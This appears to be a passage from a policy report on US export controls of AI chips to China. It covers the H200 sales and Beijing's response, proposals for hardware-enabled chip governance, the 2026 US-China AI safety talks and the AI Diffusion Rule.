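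Allen accepts that the controls made China want its own chip industry more, but he denies that this alone made the industry grow faster, because success takes more than desire. He cites a 2024 review by Bernstein, an equity research firm, of the chip targets in China's 2015 industrial plan. Bernstein expected China to beat its targets for designing and manufacturing chips but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that progress depends on how difficult a technology is, rather than on whether the United States controls it. However, the effects of difficulty and US controls are hard to separate, because some of the strictest controls apply to the equipment that is hardest to make.

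His testimony is about self-reliance. He did not tell the senators that sharing AI's benefits with China would fail to make it more careful about AI safety. That conclusion is an inference from his argument, and McGuire's claims about good faith would support it more directly.

### Whether chips resemble submarines

Allen asked the senators to imagine the United States selling China unlimited nuclear submarines. He thinks China would never expect the sales to last, so it would buy all the submarines it could, copy them as fast as possible and keep funding its own industry. By his critics' logic, China would invest less in its own submarines and the revenue would pay for even better US ones, which Allen thinks is plainly wrong.

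Chips are much harder to copy, because a company can't learn how to manufacture one just by owning it. Huawei had already shown that it could design competitive chips, but it depended on TSMC to make them. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years, and taking apart an Nvidia H200 would do little to help it.

The comparison works better for chipmaking machines, which Allen considers the most important goods to control. He says Chinese firms aggressively reverse-engineer the Western machines they buy. Before October 2022, the sellers also trained Chinese customers to use the machines and, according to his industry sources, sometimes helped develop advanced manufacturing processes.

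Nvidia's software also ties customers to its chips, so each sale could deepen China's dependence. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) describes the H200 as especially useful for training models when used with that software. Allen doubts that such advantages are enough to keep Nvidia ahead in China, where domestic firms have heavy state support and a home market big enough for them to reach an efficient scale. Dependence would also give the United States less leverage than it might seem to. McGuire expects that a decision to stop selling chips would take a few years to have an effect, and China could keep using the ones it had already bought.

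### Whether the controls have backfired

According to the Brookings commentary that defends looser rules, James Lewis of CSIS, Allen's own institution, has documented well-intentioned but badly designed export controls that often made it harder to keep a technological advantage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more narrowly that controls on chips and hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI.

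James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market by August and that it was too late for Nvidia to recover. But Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry quoted in Fortune (2026), says the controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking capability. McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce at most 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year. He adds that, under Huawei's own plans, its best chip will go from five times worse than Nvidia's to 17 times worse within two years.

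These claims are compatible. Huawei can win most of the Chinese market because better chips are scarce there, and still fall further behind Nvidia. Higher sales may eventually help it catch up, but they can't make up for the manufacturing equipment it lacks.

On lost revenue, Allen quotes the chief financial officer of the Dutch equipment maker ASML, who said in 2024 that the company bases its sales forecasts on worldwide demand for silicon wafers, regardless of which country makes them. If Chinese factories buy fewer advanced machines, factories elsewhere will buy more. The same reasoning applies to Nvidia while AI chips are scarce and other customers will buy whatever China doesn't, but it would no longer hold if demand outside China fell.

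### China's response to the H20 and H200

Epoch AI noticed that demand for smuggled chips appeared to drop when H20 sales resumed, which suggests that Chinese companies wanted the H20. The H200 was a clearer test of Beijing's own attitude, because it was a much better chip and the US government had approved its sale.

According to the newsletter AI Central, Chinese customs blocked Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026, leaving no way for a shipment to satisfy both governments. US rules required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. Brookings reports that the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers by mid-May, but none had received an H200 because of Beijing's objections.

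Beijing relented slightly in July, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) thought the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and was still committed to self-sufficiency. Deliveries began in August, but James reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

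By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne. The chips sat there despite strong demand. On the unofficial market in mainland China, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times as much as a year earlier.

Later that month Nvidia stopped shipping the chips. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter and left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast. Its chief executive didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 each, the low end of Allen's price range for leading AI chips, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, compared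 with the 850,000 that CNAS had estimated the US cap would allow.

There is little sign that the offer changed China's domestic programme, and renewed sales did not restore China's dependence on US suppliers. AI Central reports that Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese suppliers. In his thought experiment, Allen had expected China to buy submarines eagerly if given the chance, but Beijing was less willing to depend on US technology than that implied. His critics can reply that Beijing had learned from years of controls not to rely on US suppliers.

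The H200 offer did not test Mallaby's proposal, because the United States asked for a share of the proceeds rather than a commitment on AI safety. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, describes the looser controls as part of a wider détente that the Trump administration sought after China restricted rare earth exports. He warns that the administration may be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability.

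### Pegging sales to the quality of Chinese chips

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) proposes that the United States sell China only chips that match the best ones Chinese companies make in commercial quantities, and limit the number to preserve a chosen lead in compute. Prototypes wouldn't count, so a Chinese company couldn't give China access to better US chips by building a few advanced ones of its own. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving China the benefits of faster US progress. The H200 would not qualify, since it has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth.

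The limit on the number of chips would be hard to set. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. The effects of a mistake could also last a long time, because the chips would remain useful for years after the government corrected its estimate.

The Chinese government rationed the H200, so it may not welcome US chips that are no better than Huawei's. But Chinese companies seem willing to buy weaker Nvidia products. According to AsiaOne's stockpile report, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Orders that large are also why the proposal needs a limit on the number of chips.

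## The cooperation with China these analysts accept, and sharing with other countries

Several analysts who want to deny China chips still support talking to it about AI accidents and misuse. They mostly favour talks that transfer no technology, because many methods of making AI safer also make it more capable.

### RAND's case for talks without technology

Karson Elmgren, in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), also starts from the Cold War nuclear locks that Chris McGuire uses as an example. Elmgren argues that sharing them with the Soviet Union worked partly because US and Soviet experts already had a history of contact. The United States had no such history with China or Pakistan, which hindered sharing even though circumstances favoured it. Elmgren therefore wants US specialists to start meeting their Chinese counterparts now, even if they only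 restate what they agree on.

AI safety techniques are harder to share safely than locks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce answers that score better. This works for whatever values the raters hold, including Chinese Communist Party ideology. Developers can test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but they could also use the test to train the model to attack. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips.

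There is also a less direct risk. US officials refused to give Pakistan the locks because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Elmgren worries that China might likewise put AI into military systems once the technology was somewhat safer but still unreliable.

Elmgren considers risk management, incident reporting and "red lines" (the thresholds at which a model's abilities or behaviour call for greater concern) safer topics for cooperation with China. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

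Elmgren largely accepts that China's skilled researchers will find the same techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. METR's later evidence of faster progress at Anthropic strengthens that argument. But a delay of months is also harmful if the withheld technique would have prevented a serious accident in a Chinese system. The argument also works only for unpublished methods. Training on human feedback had been in the open literature for years, so refusing to discuss it would deny China very little.

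### Allen's experience with China's military

Gregory Allen wants talks too, but doubts that China's military, the PLA, will take part. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (CSIS, 2022), he imagines a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI and wrongly reports a US surprise attack. China might then launch what it believed was a counterattack and start a war. Making US systems safer would not prevent this.

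While Allen was at the Defense Department's AI centre, the department twice asked the PLA to discuss AI risks. The PLA kept the subject off the agenda both times, although Chinese officials and a senior PLA colonel had publicly called for such talks. Allen thinks China had little reason to accept because it was already getting credit for its public statements and the United States was disclosing much of its own safety work. He also doubts that China's foreign ministry can substitute for the PLA in these talks, because the PLA belongs to the Communist Party rather than the government.

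Allen's biography from the ChinaPower Podcast's *China's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* credits him with leading diplomatic engagements with foreign governments and militaries, including China's, but his own account describes only refused requests for AI talks. In December 2024, after Allen had left government, a senior Pentagon official, Ely Ratner, said China was still explicitly refusing to discuss its military modernisation, Defense One (2024) reported.

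### Views at the other institutions

CNAS has published several calls for contact with China. In *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), Ryan Fedasiuk urged both countries to reduce the danger of AI accidents despite their low trust in each other. Another commentary (2024) called for regular, structured meetings on AI safety and stability. In *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl and colleagues recommended efforts with both China and Russia to reduce AI-related nuclear risks.

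Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania of CSET set out options for limited engagement with rival powers in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019). The paper predates the chip controls and does not represent the views of the CSET researchers who later studied Chinese military procurement. The Institute for Progress has no known position on safety talks with China. Its papers on chip sales concern how much compute China would gain.

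RAND researchers who studied a possible race to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) also favoured some cooperation. According to RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), they thought cooperation would probably help both countries avoid outcomes neither wants, such as an accidental war.

### Chips that enforce conditions

Hardware-enabled mechanisms might let the United States export some chips while still enforcing conditions on them. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) examines two designs.

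The first is offline licensing. The manufacturer issues a licence signed with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before it runs. A counter on the chip uses up the licence as the chip works. When the licence runs out, the owner must request another, which the manufacturer can refuse if the chip has gone to a banned buyer. The owner can load the licence by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection.

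The second design, the fixed set, lets a chip exchange data at full speed only with a small group of chips chosen in advance. A buyer could run many AI models on one group but couldn't efficiently combine thousands of chips to train a large model. A fixed set would slow only the links that leave the group, unlike Nvidia's A800, which had slower links to every other chip.

Other proposals would check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. For a server in Singapore, that rules out all of mainland China. An owner who delayed the reply would only make the chip seem farther away.

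All of these designs fail if the owner can extract the chip's secret key or disable the checks. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers pointed out that many chips already have some of the necessary security features, but said these would need strengthening to resist well-funded attackers. In *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024), Lennart Heim, a co-author of the RAND paper, warned that owners might get around the mechanisms and that chips already in use would not have them.

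A broken location check matters more if the United States allowed the sale to China only because of the check, since the buyer then keeps a chip that would otherwise have been withheld. If the chip would have been exported anyway, the government loses some information. Even a working check would not prevent remote use, the problem CNAS raised about the H200 rule.

### The official talks of 2026

Before 2026, the two governments had held only one official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls.

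Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to try again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would develop best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. In *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of CSIS saw little sign of progress on the main technology disputes. The US trade representative said the two sides had not discussed chip controls.

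In September, days before Xi visited Washington, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Bessent again kept chip controls out of the talks. After the summit, both governments announced an incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session due by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This agreement comes closer to the military contact Allen had wanted.

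Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the incident channel or what each side would tell the other. On November 10 Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight. A week later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

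Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human must be involved in launching any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Reports of the meeting do not mention whether the dialogue session due that month took place.

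The Shenzhen understanding goes further than McGuire had expected. In 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thought this was probably the only military area in which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI. However, requiring a person to approve an operation gives up much less of those advantages than it may seem to, because AI could still choose the targets and plan the attack.

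In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a more definite arrangement, modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They think such contacts last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get some practical or strategic value. By that standard, "risks and benefits" is a very broad subject for the new dialogue. Allen, Heim, Fist and Janet Egan are not known to have publicly assessed the September and November agreements.

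### Whether chip controls get in the way

The Geneva meeting supports an objection to the analysts' position. If China's main interest in AI talks is to get the chip controls lifted, the controls may prevent serious discussion of anything else. To address this, Sebastian Mallaby proposes offering looser controls as part of a deal.

Most analysts who have addressed the problem would keep safety talks separate from export controls. Scott Singer, in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), supports talks but says the United States should reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024. McGuire wants talks only about safety, alongside much tighter controls, which he estimates could extend the US lead from eight months to between 18 and 24. China might then accept limits on its own AI in return for modest limits on more powerful US systems, and fear of detection and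 reprisal would make it more likely to comply.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, agree that the talks should exclude chip controls, but they want technical discussions instead of a negotiation. Experts would compare their methods of testing models and reducing specific risks, and each government would then take the precautions it thought worthwhile. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which neither country's restraint depended on the other's. They also warn against using safety talks to hold back Chinese models, which China would see as an attack on its competitiveness.

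Their approach avoids the problem of enforcing a bargain, but it can only produce measures that each country already considers in its own interest. It would do little about a model whose release mainly endangered other countries. McGuire's approach aims at that harder problem, but China might respond to greater pressure by racing faster instead of accepting limits.

Talks may be useful to the United States even without an agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, says they help Washington learn what China is doing in AI and where it is vulnerable (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Some Chinese experts, including Xiao of Tsinghua University, also think the two countries can work together on safety while they compete (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

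The record so far partly supports keeping the subjects apart. The PLA refused the Pentagon's two requests before the October 2022 controls existed, so those controls can't explain that. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still met Trump and, by Bessent's account, agreed to the military understanding. However, none of the 2026 agreements would require China to slow its AI development, so they don't show that it would accept burdensome limits while the controls remain.

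### Sharing with other countries

The controls also depend on countries other than China. Some make chipmaking equipment, and others host data centres or trading companies through which Chinese firms could get US chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to set terms for all of them. Heim explained it that month in RAND's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It divided the world into three tiers:

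- The United States and 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could get chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s from 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards this cap, and companies that met US security standards could get many more.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none.

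Countries and companies in the middle tier could get more chips by protecting them better. US cloud companies could also build data centres in middle-tier countries under a general authorisation, but had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. These were commercial sales, so calling the rule benefit sharing is an inference, but the rule resembles the conditional access that Heim and his co-authors discussed in the GovAI report.

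In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule would burden US companies and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, even though the rule was meant partly to bring countries into a US-led network. The administration turned instead to agreements with individual governments, beginning with Gulf states.

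Supporters of sharing argue that generous access would help the United States keep chips from China. A country that relies on US chips, models or funding has something to lose if it lets chips leak to China, and less reason to turn to Chinese suppliers. Egan argued for such partnerships in CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). China is competing for the same countries. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

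There is little direct evidence that sharing wins support for the controls. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own controls in 2023, but both were already US allies with advanced chip industries, so their decisions are weak evidence of how poorer countries would respond to an offer of chips or money. Sharing chips can also undermine the controls. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand would benefit from more compute, but the November 2026 rule treats them as possible routes for chips to reach China.

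Access to models running in US data centres would avoid that risk, since no chips would leave the country. Money would also avoid it, provided the recipient didn't spend it on chips that could be diverted. Neither would fully satisfy a government that wants computing power under its own control, and the United States could cut off remote access much faster than it could recover chips it had already sold.
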